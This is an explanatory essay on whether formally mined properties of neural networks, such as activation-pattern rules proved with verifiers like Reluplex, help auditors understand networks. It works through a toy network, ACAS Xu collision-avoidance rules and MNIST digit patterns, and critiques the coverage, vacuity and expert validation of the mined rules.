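# Do formally mined properties of neural networks help people understand and audit them?

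## What a mined property says and what an auditor needs from it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well on a set of examples. Usually nobody writes down what it should do on all other inputs. An auditor is anyone who must judge the network's behaviour without having built it, such as a regulator, a safety engineer or an outside evaluator. Auditors can compare ordinary safety-critical software with its written requirements, but a trained network often has none, which makes it harder to audit.

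Formal verification proves statements about programs instead of sampling their behaviour with tests. A neural network verifier is a program that takes a network and a statement about it, and tries either to prove the statement or to find an input that violates it. The statement usually consists of a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) writes it as "for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))", where f is the network. Somebody has to supply P and Q, which *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) calls often impractical, if not impossible, for networks that read images or text. It also observes that research has mostly concentrated on local robustness, the requirement that small changes to a given input leave the output unchanged. Specifying that requirement takes hardly any knowledge of the task.

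Property mining derives preconditions from the trained network rather than from a requirements document. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues proposed this in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They fix a postcondition, typically "the network's answer is class c", and search for a condition on the network's internal state that guarantees it. The result is a mined property, a rule of the form "if the precondition holds, the output satisfies the postcondition".

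### Neurons that are on or off

These networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the total. In most of this work the function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(s) = max(0, s). A ReLU neuron is called on when its output is above zero and off when it is zero.

An activation pattern specifies which neurons must be on and which must be off, and leaves the rest free. The original work used only these on/off conditions. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that grew out of that work and also accepts thresholds, so a pattern can require a neuron's value to be above or below some number.

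On/off patterns are attractive because they simplify the mathematics. A ReLU neuron either outputs zero or passes its sum through unchanged. If a pattern fixes the state of every neuron up to some layer, the network up to that layer is a linear function of the input, and each "on" or "off" becomes one linear inequality. The inputs that satisfy all the inequalities form a convex region, one with flat sides and no dents. An input property is a mined property whose precondition is a single such region. A layer property constrains only the neurons of one hidden layer. The earlier layers can produce the same pattern in many ways, so a layer property can cover many convex input regions.

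### A network small enough to work by hand

Gopinath and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two scores, y1 and y2. It assigns label 1 when y1 is greater than y2. In between lie two layers of two neurons. With A and B for the neurons of the first layer and C and D for those of the second, the network computes:

- A = ReLU(x1 − x2) and B = ReLU(x1 + x2)
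- C = ReLU(0.5A − 0.2B) and D = ReLU(−0.5A + 0.1B)
- y1 = C − D and y2 = D − C

For the input (1, −1) this gives A = 2 and B = 0, then C = 1 and D = 0, then y1 = 1 and y2 = −1. The label is 1.

The mined rule is that if A is on and B is off, the label is 1. "A on" means x1 − x2 > 0, and "B off" means x1 + x2 ≤ 0. When A is positive and B = 0, C = 0.5A and D = 0, so y1 = 0.5A, which is greater than y2 = −0.5A. This proves the rule for infinitely many inputs, which testing could not have done.

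The paper doesn't report how much of the network's behaviour the rule captures, but we can calculate this from the weights if we assume that the inputs are spread evenly over the square where x1 and x2 both run from −1 to 1. The square has area 4, and its diagonals cut it into four triangles of area 1. Each triangle matches one combination of states for A and B.

| A | B | Triangle | What the network does there |
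|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | bottom | label 1 everywhere |
| on | on | right | label 1 on 5/7 of it, label 2 on 1/6, a tie on the rest |
| off | on | top | label 2 everywhere |
| off | off | left | a tie everywhere, both scores being zero |

Only the right-hand triangle needs a calculation. C is on when 0.5A > 0.2B, or A > 0.4B. D is on when A < 0.2B, so they are never on together, and y1 exceeds y2 exactly when C is on. Substituting the formulas for A and B gives x1 − x2 > 0.4(x1 + x2), which simplifies to x2 < (3/7)x1. In this triangle x2 runs from −x1 to x1, so at each value of x1 the part with label 1 has height x1 + (3/7)x1 = (10/7)x1. Integrating this height from x1 = 0 to x1 = 1 gives an area of 10/7 × 1/2 = 5/7.

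The network therefore gives label 1 to an area of 1 + 5/7 = 12/7. The rule covers the bottom triangle, which has an area of 1, so it covers 1 ÷ (12/7) = 7/12, or about 58%, of the inputs that the network labels 1.

A rule from the next layer, "if C is on and D is off, the label is 1", appears to do better because it covers all 12/7. But y1 − y2 equals 2(C − D), and C and D are never on together, so "C on and D off" is equivalent to "y1 greater than y2". A reader learns from this rule how the last layer adds up its inputs, but nothing about which network inputs get label 1.

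### How the rules come out of the network

Iterative relaxation, one of the 2019 paper's two mining methods, starts from a single input and the state of every neuron when the network processes it. For (1, −1), A and C are on, and B and D are off. The algorithm then removes the conditions on whole layers, beginning with the last, and after each step uses a verifier to check whether the remaining conditions still guarantee the label. The guarantee holds without the conditions on C and D but fails when those on A and B are also removed, so the algorithm restores that layer's conditions and tries removing them one at a time. Without "B off", the input (4, 3) is a counterexample because it gives A = 1 and B = 7, and the network outputs label 2. Without "A on", the input (−1, 0) switches both neurons off and produces a tie. Both conditions are therefore necessary, and together they form the rule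 above.

The result is minimal in that no remaining condition can be removed. It may not be the weakest rule available, because finding that rule would require searching a number of patterns that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The greedy version needs at most as many verifier calls as the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the widest layer, though each call can still be slow.

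Decision-tree learning takes less computation and relies on data. It runs the network on many inputs and records which neurons in a chosen layer are on and whether the postcondition holds. A standard algorithm then learns to predict the outcome from a tree of yes/no questions about the neurons. Every path through the tree that ends in a single outcome is a candidate rule. Gopinath and colleagues show this on the toy network with five inputs. Two of them, (0, −1) and (1, −1), share the pattern "A on, B off" and both get label 1, so that path yields the rule. The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) share the pattern "both on" but get different labels, so no rule comes from that path. The missing 5/12 of label 1 falls under this second pattern, where the on/off states of the first layer do not separate the two labels.

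A rule from a tree is at first only validated, meaning that it held on a sample of data. To prove it, a verifier searches for an input that satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition. The search can end in a proof, a counterexample, or an inconclusive run, the three outcomes that *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes for robustness questions. For networks built from piecewise-linear parts such as ReLU, the problem can in principle be solved exactly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that in practice tools often relax the problem for speed and bound the output in a way that accounts for the approximation error.

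When a rule has a counterexample, the 2019 method adds conditions that fix every neuron in the layer that was in the same state for all the inputs supporting the pattern. If the rule still fails, the method fixes the entire layer to the state produced by a single input, and if that also fails, it discards the rule. Each added condition makes the proof easier and can shrink but never enlarge the set of inputs it covers.

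### True rules that tell an auditor nothing

In formal verification, a statement that holds too easily is said to pass vacuously. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, give the example of the requirement that an acknowledgment follow every request. A system that never produces a request meets this requirement, so the verifier reports success. They cite researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

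Mining starts from real inputs, so at least one of them always satisfies a mined rule's precondition. The rule can still be vacuous if almost no other real input does. Gopinath and colleagues write that input properties "often have tiny support", where support is the number of inputs in a dataset that satisfy the precondition. They say a property built from the complete state of the network on one input may fit only that input and a few close neighbours. This is because even a hundred neurons have 2^100 conceivable combinations of on and off, roughly 10^30. Most of these can never occur, but a dataset of tens of thousands of images still contains few examples, if any, of each one that can.

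The obvious remedy is to constrain fewer neurons. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) argues that a pattern with fewer neurons can cover a much larger part of the input space, so verification can apply to more unseen data. Moving to a later layer has a similar effect. But a rule at a later layer can be vacuous, like the toy rule about C and D, because its precondition merely restates the output. According to the 2019 paper, a layer property too close to the output may cover all possible input properties, "which is uninteresting".

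The two defects need different checks. Counting the inputs a rule covers shows whether it is too narrow. A restatement passes that check because it covers every input with the label and is never wrong. To detect it, an auditor has to examine how the output depends on the chosen layer. Useful rules, if there are any, must lie somewhere between these extremes, and no theorem establishes where. The 2019 paper's advice is that the choice of layer depends on the application.

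### A proof about the network is not a proof that it is right

Suppose the correct label in the toy example is 1 exactly when x1 is positive. Half of the bottom triangle has a negative x1, so the network is wrong on half of the inputs the rule covers. The proof is still valid because it concerns what the network outputs and does not involve the correct label.

This happens with real networks too. Gopinath and colleagues took an image of a handwritten 1 that a network had misread as a 2, extracted the activation pattern, and computed a box of further images that the network misreads in the same way. They reasonably offer this as a debugging aid, since a developer can study the images and retrain on them. But an auditor who takes "every image in this region receives the label 2" as reassurance has misunderstood the guarantee, because the label is wrong for those images.

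### Four tests

A mined property must be more than true to help someone understand or audit a network. Four tests matter for the cases that follow: what exactly the proof establishes, how many real inputs the rule covers, how long the rule is, and whether people perform better after reading it.

A proved property may cover a whole region of inputs or only one. In Prophecy, Gopinath and colleagues first draw a box around the training inputs that support a rule and another around the neuron values they produce, then use a verifier to try to prove the label inside those boxes. The verifier checks each rival label separately, so it may rule out some and run out of time on others. If any check fails, the tool restricts the neuron values to those of a single input, and if that also fails, it restricts the input too. This last attempt always succeeds, so the procedure is guaranteed to stop, but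 it proves only the network's label for that one input. An auditor therefore needs to know which region a proof covers as well as whether it succeeded.

Coverage is the share of relevant real inputs that satisfy the precondition. Within one class, it is called recall, so the toy rule has a recall of 7/12 for label 1. Precision is the share of inputs satisfying the precondition for which the postcondition also holds. A proof over the whole pattern guarantees 100% precision but does not determine coverage.

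The toy calculation measured the rule's coverage by area, which was legitimate only because it assumed evenly spread inputs. If the inputs the network meets in use all lay close to (1, 0), the rule would cover none of them, even though it would still cover 7/12 of the area. The problem is severe for images, since nearly every possible arrangement of pixels is noise. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that most attempts to define correctness for a network depend on the distribution of inputs it will encounter. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, ran into this problem with verified regions around individual data points. The regions were too tight to let them verify inputs from the test set, which is one reason they turned to activation patterns.

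In a toy example, the rule is two short inequalities, so its length is easy to overlook. For a network that takes 784-pixel digit images, an input property that fixes twenty neurons consists of twenty inequalities with up to 784 coefficients each, which can total more than 15,000 numbers. According to the 2019 paper, such properties are useful as explanations only if people can understand them, which is easy when the inputs have few dimensions but may be hard for images. One way to simplify such a property is to replace its region with a box inside it, defined by a lower and an upper bound for each input. Another is to look for a small set of input features that guarantees the decision by itself, which is the idea behind the sufficient explanations in a later section.

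Using boxes reduces coverage. In the toy network, the largest box by area inside the bottom triangle has x1 between −1/2 and 1/2 and x2 between −1 and −1/2. It is easy to read, but it has half the area of the triangle, so it explains only 7/24 of label 1, compared with 7/12 for the triangle.

The remaining test is about people, and it depends on what "understanding" means. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, reviewed 32 papers with experiments on machine explanations. Every quantitative measure of understanding they know of concerns the task (what the correct answer is), the model's decisions (what the model will answer), or the model's errors (whether a given answer is wrong). A person can understand one of these without another, for example by predicting every output of the toy network without knowing which outputs are right. On this account,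 algorithm auditors need to know about the model's decisions and its errors to judge whether both conform to laws and regulations.

Chen and colleagues then argue that an explanation computed from the model alone can help a person understand the model's decisions, but not the task or the model's errors, unless the person already knows something about the task. The person already sees the input and the predicted label. By assumption, that label is the best answer the model can give. The explanation adds facts about the model, but it is connected to the correct answer only through the model, so it cannot tell the person anything new about whether the label is correct. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the explanation highlights the word "basketball", the alien can learn that the model links this string with sport, but not whether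 the model should.

The positive half of this result applies when the person does not see the predicted label. It is an upper limit for a reader who makes rational use of everything available, so actual readers may do worse. The negative half assumes a reader with no intuitions about the task, but most auditors have some. Chen and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the right answers can learn a good deal about errors from an explanation. Read this way, the theorem allows for explanations that expose errors, provided that somebody supplies the knowledge to judge the explanations by.

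Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 242 people saw a model's prediction and a highlighted feature, then guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants agreed with the prediction 54.32% of the time when the features had their real names, age and education, and 70.64% of the time when they were called "feature A" and "feature B". This fits the idea that people rely on a model when they cannot judge the reasons for its predictions. But the predictions were artificial, the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly substantiate their theorems.

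The theoretical argument applies to a proved rule, because the proof uses the network's weights and no other information about the task. The rule may help an auditor predict what the network will do. On the toy network, a reader of the rule can tell that (0.2, −0.9) gets label 1, but the rule doesn't cover (0.9, −0.2), which also gets label 1. To learn about errors, the auditor also needs either expert knowledge, as with the aircraft collision-avoidance network whose mined rules specialists reviewed, or data with correct labels. Chen and colleagues recommend including information about errors in the explanation, such as how accurate the model is when a certain feature matters to its decision. Prophecy has a similar option, which mines separate rules for inputs that the network classifies correctly and inputs that it gets wrong. These rules do carry information about errors, but that information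 is validated rather than proved, because for digits or photographs there is no formula for the correct label that a verifier could use.

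## An aircraft collision-avoidance network whose rules experts confirmed

The strongest early evidence that people can use mined properties comes from ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on avoiding other aircraft. Its designers computed a very large table of advice for fixed values of the inputs, then trained neural networks to approximate it because networks need much less storage. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), an earlier verification study, the US Federal Aviation Administration was exploring a version with 45 networks. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

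All 45 networks take the same five inputs. Sheikhi and Bak, in *ACAS Xu Benchmarks*, list them as follows, calling the other aircraft the intruder:

- range: the distance between the two aircraft, in feet
- θ: the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ: the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- v_own and v_int: the speeds of the aircraft and the intruder, in feet per second

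*UR4NNV* (2024) specifies that both angles are measured counterclockwise from −π to π. A positive θ therefore means the intruder is on the left, and a ψ close to −π or π means the two aircraft are flying in opposite directions. The network chooses among five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means do nothing, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

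These inputs make ACAS Xu an unusually favourable case because a reader can sketch the situation a rule describes and judge whether the advice makes sense. Engineers also knew the task well enough to write some requirements by hand. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the verifier of that name, used ACAS Xu as its case study and proved several such requirements, including that a distant intruder leads to "clear of conflict".

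### What the mining produced

Gopinath and colleagues studied one network with six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, using 384,221 inputs with known advisories. They applied the decision-tree method to the first five layers. Their appendix has one row for each of the 25 pairings of a layer with an advisory, and the counts add up to 44,971 patterns. At this stage the patterns were only candidates that had held on the data.

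No one will read all 44,971 patterns, so it matters how much of the data the largest ones cover. The largest, a "clear of conflict" pattern at layer 5, has a support of 109,417 inputs, or 28% of the data. The largest pattern for any of the four turns has a support of 2,138 inputs, or 0.6%.

Part of this gap arises because "clear of conflict" is by far the most common advisory. We can roughly correct for that. Patterns from one decision tree do not overlap, so the total support of an advisory's patterns at one layer is a lower limit on how many inputs have that advisory. By this measure the large "clear of conflict" pattern covers at most 44% of the inputs with its advisory, while no pattern for a turn covers more than about 17%. (The calculation leaves out one entry in the appendix, a total support of 2,237,734 for "clear of conflict" at layer 5, which is almost six times the size of the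 dataset and must be an error.)

An auditor has good reason to begin with "clear of conflict", since wrongly doing nothing is the more dangerous mistake. But the system exists to advise turns, and mining broke the turn advisories into thousands of small pieces. Later work separately measured coverage for one of these advisories, "weak left".

### One pattern from mining to proof

As mined, the layer-5 pattern with a support of 109,417 did not imply "clear of conflict". Gopinath and colleagues had to strengthen it until it constrained 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. Reluplex then proved the rule in 5 minutes.

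The paper does not report how many training inputs satisfy the strengthened rule, but the number must be between 195 and 109,417. It is at least 195 because the paper later proves that every input in a certain region satisfies the rule, and 195 training inputs with this advisory lie in that region. The upper limit follows because adding conditions to a rule cannot increase the number of inputs that satisfy it.

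The true figure may well be at the top of this range. The method first strengthens a pattern by adding only conditions that all of its supporting inputs already meet, so it loses none of them. A rule that fixes 48 neurons and leaves two free is consistent with this. But an earlier version of the paper mentions two rounds of strengthening and says that all 50 neurons had to be fixed. This sounds more like the final step, which copies the state of the whole layer from a single input and could lose most of the support. The paper does not make clear whether the proved rule covers 28% of the data or 0.05%, a difference that matters greatly to an auditor.

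Even with its full support, the rule would help a human reader little. It consists of 48 on/off conditions on neurons in the fifth layer, which, unlike the network's inputs, have no names or units. Each neuron depends on the 200 neurons in the layers before it, so the rule corresponds to a union of very many convex regions of the input space.

### The rules that people could read

To obtain rules about the inputs themselves, Gopinath and colleagues took training inputs that satisfied the layer-5 pattern and recorded the state of every neuron up to that layer. Each distinct combination of states gives one input property. They proved 3,600 of these properties, all for "clear of conflict", from 5,532 training inputs. That is about 1.5 inputs per property and 1.4% of the data. They expect input properties to have such tiny support.

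They then replaced regions with boxes. The table below shows two boxes they give as examples and a third rule they found by a different method.

| Input | Intruder behind on the left | Intruder very close | Speeds irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| range (feet) | 31,900 to 37,976 | 499 | 48,608 |
| θ (radians) | 1.684 to 2.5133 | −0.314 ≤ θ ≤ −3.14, as printed | −3.14 |
| ψ (radians) | −2.83 | −3.14 to 0 | −2.83 |
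| v_own (feet per second) | 414.3 to 506.86 | 100 to 571 | any |
| v_int (feet per second) | 300 | 0 to 150 | any |
| Advisory | clear of conflict | strong left | clear of conflict |

In the box where the intruder is behind on the left, it is about 10 to 12 kilometres away, somewhere between directly left and well behind, and is flying in almost the opposite direction. If both aircraft fly straight, the distance between them is growing nearly everywhere in the box. In the one corner where it is still shrinking, it starts to grow within a second. "Clear of conflict" is therefore plainly sensible advice, and a reader can work this out without knowing anything about neural networks.

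However, the box fixes ψ and v_int at single values, so it has no volume in the five-dimensional input space. In flight these quantities vary continuously, so they will almost never equal −2.83 and 300 exactly. Of the 20 boxes printed in the appendix, 18 also fix at least one input at a single value.

This is because the method makes each box as wide as possible without extending it beyond the smallest and largest values among the training inputs that support the rule. If all of those inputs have ψ = −2.83, the box does too. The training data appear to lie on a grid (2.83 is 0.9π, and 48,608 feet is eight nautical miles), so this happens often. The region where the rule applies may well be wider than the box, but readers cannot tell from the box by how much.

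As printed, the box for the very close intruder contains no inputs, because no number is both at least −0.314 and at most −3.14, so the rule is vacuously true. Slides by Păsăreanu in *SafeDNN*, a NASA project on the safety of neural networks, give the bounds in the same order, which suggests that the mistake is the authors' own. Swapping the bounds gives a sensible rule, in which the intruder is about 150 metres away on the right, anywhere from 18 degrees off the nose to directly behind, and a strong left turn leads away from it. The misprint could in principle be an extra minus sign before 3.14 instead, but removing it would put most of the intruder's positions on the left, where a left turn makes less sense. Even with the bounds swapped, this box has no volume either, because range has a single value. The rule also can't be one of the 3,600 proved properties if those all conclude "clear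 of conflict", as the appendix indicates.

### The rule in which speed does not matter

The third rule in the table began with a "clear of conflict" pattern at layer 2, which had a support of about 51,700 inputs. Gopinath and colleagues took one input that satisfied the pattern and fixed all five of its values. They then released the values one at a time, using the verifier to check whether the values still fixed guaranteed the pattern. Both speeds could be released, so the three remaining values are a sufficient explanation of the decision.

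This rule is much shorter than the boxes because it uses only three numbers. The intruder is about 15 kilometres directly behind and flying in almost the opposite direction. The aircraft are moving apart whatever their speeds, so the speeds should not matter, and the rule shows that they do not affect the network's output in these cases. Testing could have suggested this but could not have established it for every pair of speeds.

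The proof covers the full range of two inputs, but only at a single setting of the other three. It does not extend to an intruder at 48,600 feet, or to one a degree away from directly behind. Nor does it support the general statement about distant aircraft behind that a person will naturally read into it, though that statement is probably true of the network.

### What the expert confirmation amounts to

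Gopinath and colleagues report that experts on the system validated their findings, and they call the rule about speeds "a valid and novel property" of the network. They do not say how many experts took part or what procedure the experts followed, so readers cannot tell whether the experts examined three rules or hundreds, whether they rejected any, or what would have led them to reject one.

The meaning of "valid" is also unclear here. If it means that the network has the property, the experts added nothing to the verifier's result. A more interesting reading is that the advice is correct. The proof cannot show that, but the experts had the knowledge of the task that Chen and colleagues argue is needed. "Novel" presumably means that nobody had written this requirement down before. If so, mining produced a specification that the engineers lacked, as its inventors had hoped.

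But the rule about speeds was easy to confirm, because anyone who draws the situation can see that two aircraft flying apart need no avoiding manoeuvre. Confirming a correct rule does not show that experts would catch a bad one. A better test would have mixed in rules from a faulty network and counted how many the experts caught.

One box in the paper's appendix would have been a good candidate for such a test. It covers distances from 20,134 to 51,676 feet, θ from −3.13 to 1.14, ψ = −3.14, v_own from 911 to 1,200 and v_int from 110 to 150, and its listed advisory is "clear of conflict". The box includes cases where θ = 0 and the intruder is straight ahead, flying directly towards the aircraft. At the shortest distance, the two would meet in 15 to 20 seconds.

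The appendix lists the box without comment. One of the bounds for θ could be a misprint. The box could also extend beyond what the authors checked, because the requirement they were working on excludes intruders within 0.7 radians, or 40 degrees, of straight ahead. Or the network may really output "clear of conflict" there, which could be right if the aircraft are far apart in altitude and wrong if they are not. Readers can't tell which from the box, because it doesn't show τ, which is a constant of the network.

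This example partly supports the case for mined rules. The box took a minute to read, and it identifies a specific input on which an auditor could run the network. The same number of random tests would have been unlikely to identify that input. However, the box appeared in a list of proved results, in a paper that reports expert validation, and nothing in the paper indicates that anyone noticed it.

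*DeepSafe* grouped ACAS Xu inputs with the same advisory into clusters and used Reluplex to search each cluster for an input with a different advisory. It found none in 18 clusters, which domain experts confirmed were safe. It did find such inputs in six others, but the experts dismissed them as small-range or border cases of little interest. Their judgement may have been correct, and if so it saved the researchers from investigating harmless differences near a boundary between two advisories. But this kind of audit relies heavily on the experts' unrecorded opinion about which failures count.

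Neither study measured whether the rules helped people do anything better. An expert who recognises a rule as correct has understood the rule, but may be no better at predicting the network's output on other inputs or at finding the network's mistakes.

### Mined rules as steps in longer proofs

The clearest measured benefit was to the verifier. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that every input in a region A leads to an advisory B. If a pattern σ at a middle layer guarantees B, the engineer can first prove that every input in A produces σ, using only the layers up to σ, and then prove that σ leads to B, using only the layers after it.

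Smaller networks are easier for Reluplex to verify because it may have to split the problem into cases. It treats the network as linear equations with ReLU constraints, starts from values that may violate some of those constraints, and then tries to repair the violations. Where repair fails, it has to handle the cases of a neuron being on and off separately. Each split can double the work, so cutting the network in two can greatly reduce it. The pattern also fixes in advance whether most neurons at the cut are on or off.

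Gopinath and colleagues tried this on three requirements that others had already attempted to verify with Reluplex. All three state that the network should output "clear of conflict" for inputs in a certain region.

| Region | Reluplex alone | With mined patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder 36,000 to 60,760 feet away, to the left or behind, flying the opposite way, both aircraft fast | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
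| Intruder 12,000 to 62,000 feet away, to either side or behind, flying the opposite way | no result after 12 hours | 1 hour, then parallel jobs of up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Intruder more than 55,947 feet away, within limits on the other inputs | about 5 hours | 6 minutes, then parallel jobs of up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

For the requirement whose proof time fell from 31 minutes to 7, all 195 training inputs in the region satisfied the layer-5 pattern. Reluplex took 5 minutes to prove that the strengthened pattern leads to "clear of conflict" and 2 minutes to prove that every input in the region satisfies that pattern.

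For the requirement that had timed out, the same pattern covered only 5,276 of the 7,618 training inputs in the region, or 69%. The researchers therefore split the check into parts. They recorded the neuron states up to layer 5 for each covered input and ran a separate check for each distinct combination, which took an hour in parallel. They then drew boxes around the parts they had already checked and checked everything outside the boxes, again in parallel. The requirement with the distant intruder needed the same steps, because the pattern covered only 256 of its 441 training inputs.

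These figures do not isolate the contribution of the mined rules. The 7 minutes cover the two proofs but not the mining. For the two harder requirements, the paper compares a single Reluplex run with many parallel runs, and it reports the time of the longest parallel run instead of the total computing time. Dividing the region into pieces without mined patterns might also have helped, but the paper reports no such test. Other verifiers of the period could check ACAS Xu requirements many times faster than Reluplex without mined rules, so 31 minutes was not the best available time for a direct proof.

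A pattern can also save work when several requirements have the same conclusion, because the second step of the proof needs to be done only once. Gopinath and colleagues list this reuse as an application of Prophecy in their later description of the tool. But in the 2019 results, the simple two-step proof worked for only one of the three requirements, even though all three shared a conclusion and the authors selected the same layer-5 pattern for each.

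Still, this use of mined rules avoids most of the problems in the previous sections. The auditor reads the requirement, which an engineer wrote in feet and radians, and doesn't have to read the 48 conditions, which are only a step in the proof. A pattern with poor coverage takes extra time but cannot make a false requirement pass. The rules can therefore help someone audit the network even if they don't help anyone understand it.

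The auditor still has to trust that the verifier checked the requirement as written. An erratum to the 2019 paper corrects the definitions of all three requirements. An earlier version had listed the 31 minutes for a different region, the one with the distant intruder. A reader of that version would have been wrong about which situations the 7-minute proof covered, even though the proof was sound.

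### Whether the result carries over to images and text

Researchers still cite ACAS Xu as a reason for optimism. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends Reluplex to the convolutional networks common in image processing, takes the success on ACAS Xu as a sign that the technique has potential for real-world networks. This claim is about whether proofs will finish, and faster verifiers can make it more plausible. We need separate evidence that people will be able to use the resulting rules, because their ability to do so with ACAS Xu depended on features of that system that faster verifiers don't provide.

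A box for ACAS Xu has ten bounds, while one for a 784-pixel digit image has 1,568. The image box is harder to judge partly because it has more bounds, but also because people recognize digits without knowing anything about individual pixels. An expert can reject a rule that tells an aircraft to do nothing when an intruder is approaching head-on, but no expert has an opinion on whether pixel 311 should lie between 0.2 and 0.4. A picture of the box may help, but the reader is then judging a few example images instead of the rule.

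Using mined rules as proof steps also requires a starting region A. Engineers could define one for ACAS Xu by limiting distance, angle and speed. Nobody knows how to specify the region containing all pictures of a truck, so for photographs the only available regions are usually small neighbourhoods around individual images. Shorter proofs would still be useful there, but they would establish only local robustness, which is much weaker than the ACAS Xu requirements.

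Boxes work less well for text. A network receives each word or part of a word as a list of numbers, and most points between two such lists don't correspond to any text. A box could therefore contain infinitely many inputs but only one real sentence. A useful condition would have to be something like "the sentence contains a negation", which is not a range of input values.

The ACAS Xu rules were readable because the network's inputs had names, and researchers have tried to make rules for image networks readable in the same way. Păsăreanu's slides describe rules for a car detector that refer to the weather, the time of day or the distance to the nearest car. The images came from a simulator that recorded these features for every scene. The researchers measured the rules' precision on test images but did not prove the rules.

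## Handwritten digits and the share of real images a proved pattern covers

In their 2019 paper, Gopinath and colleagues also mined rules about images and drew them as pictures so that people could read them. They used MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They kept their network tiny, with ten layers of ten neurons each, so that Reluplex could handle it.

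They mined 22 input properties by iterative relaxation and eight layer properties with decision trees, none of them for the digit 7. Half of the input properties have a support of 19 images or fewer, and one fixes all 100 neurons and fits a single image. But the largest, a rule for the digit 6 that fixes 11 neurons, has a support of 3,904 images. MNIST has about 6,000 training images of each digit, so this rule covers roughly two thirds of the sixes.

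Six of the layer properties have supports between 3,075 and 5,333, which is between half and nine tenths of a digit's images. The other two supports, 19,962 for a rule about 0 and 18,735 for a rule about 1, are hard to believe, because together they would mean that the network classifies almost two thirds of the dataset as a 0 or a 1. The paper doesn't mark which of the layer properties Reluplex proved.

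### What a developer could see in the pictures

To visualize an input property, Gopinath and colleagues computed a box inside its region, with a lower and upper bound for each pixel. They then made one image with every pixel at its lower bound, another with every pixel at its upper bound, and a few with values in between. For a layer property, they picked five training images that satisfied it and visualized a box for each.

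The pictures show which images a rule groups together. Images that satisfy the same input property look alike, while images that satisfy the same layer property show the same digit written in different ways. A developer could look at the pictures to check whether a rule for 0 covers both narrow and round zeros.

The pictures don't show which pixels the decision depends on. If a pixel's bounds are far apart, it can vary within the box without changing the label. But if they are close together, the reader can't tell why, because the box, like those for ACAS Xu, spans only the values found in the rule's supporting images. A corner pixel that is blank in all of those images stays blank in the box even if the network ignores it. If a rule had only one supporting image, the lower and upper pictures would both be that image.

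Gopinath and colleagues suggest that developers can examine these pictures to get a sense of what contributed to a decision, but they don't report testing this with developers.

They also used digit patterns to speed up a larger network, which doesn't require anyone to interpret the patterns. When an image matched a pattern at an early layer, the network took its label from the pattern and skipped the rest of the computation. Using patterns that passed a 98% accuracy threshold on separate data saved 22% of the running time and lowered accuracy from 99.43% to 99.03%, which is 40 more errors per 10,000 images. Proved patterns would have added no errors, but the researchers skipped the proofs because they required too much computation.

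### Why small neighbourhoods cover no test images

Geng and colleagues turned to activation patterns because proofs of local robustness cover too little. Such a proof applies only to a small neighbourhood of a given image. A neighbourhood of radius 0.05 usually means every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.05, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart.

Two images of the same digit are almost always far apart by this measure. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel changes some pixels from black to white, so the distance is close to 1 even though a person would hardly notice the shift.

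Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 together with the most similar training image. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, the 2024 follow-up, gives the distance between them as about 0.53. But an adversarial example, an image altered slightly so that the network misreads it, lies only 0.2 from the training image. The network reads it as an 8. No proof can cover a neighbourhood that contains a misread image, so the provable neighbourhood ends well short of the test image. According to the follow-up, neighbourhoods of radius 0.2 around the training images contain none of the MNIST test images, so coverage would be 0% even if a verifier could prove all of them.

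This comparison is somewhat unfair to neighbourhood proofs. An auditor can run one on each new image, so the image's distance from the training images doesn't matter. The images in a small neighbourhood also look nearly the same, so a person who knows the correct label of one knows it for the rest, and a proof that the network's label stays constant also proves that it stays correct. Nobody can be sure of the correct label across a larger region that contains thousands of different digits and an unknown amount of noise.

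### Mining one pattern per digit

Geng and colleagues replace the neighbourhoods with one activation pattern for each digit, drawn from all hidden layers at once. Their algorithm passes every training image of the digit through the network and counts how often each neuron is on. It then uses a number δ, the relaxing factor, which lies between 0.5 and 1:

- If a neuron is on for at least a share δ of the images, the pattern requires it to be on.
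- If a neuron is on for at most a share 1 − δ of the images, the pattern requires it to be off.
- All other neurons are free.

When the "relaxing factor" δ is 1, the pattern contains only neurons that behave identically on every training image of the digit. Lowering δ loosens the condition for including a neuron, so the pattern contains more neurons and fewer images satisfy it.

A small example from the paper makes this concrete. A network with six neurons classifies points in a plane, and ten of the points have label 1. Their neuron states are:

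| Number of points | Neuron 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | on | on | off | off | on | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | off | on | off |
| 1 | on | on | off | off | on | on |

Neurons 2 to 5 are in the same state for all ten points, so at δ = 1 the pattern fixes those four and covers every point. Neuron 6 is off for nine of the ten, so at δ = 0.9 the pattern fixes it too, and coverage falls to nine points. Neuron 1 is on for eight of the ten, so at δ = 0.8 the pattern fixes all six neurons and covers only seven points.

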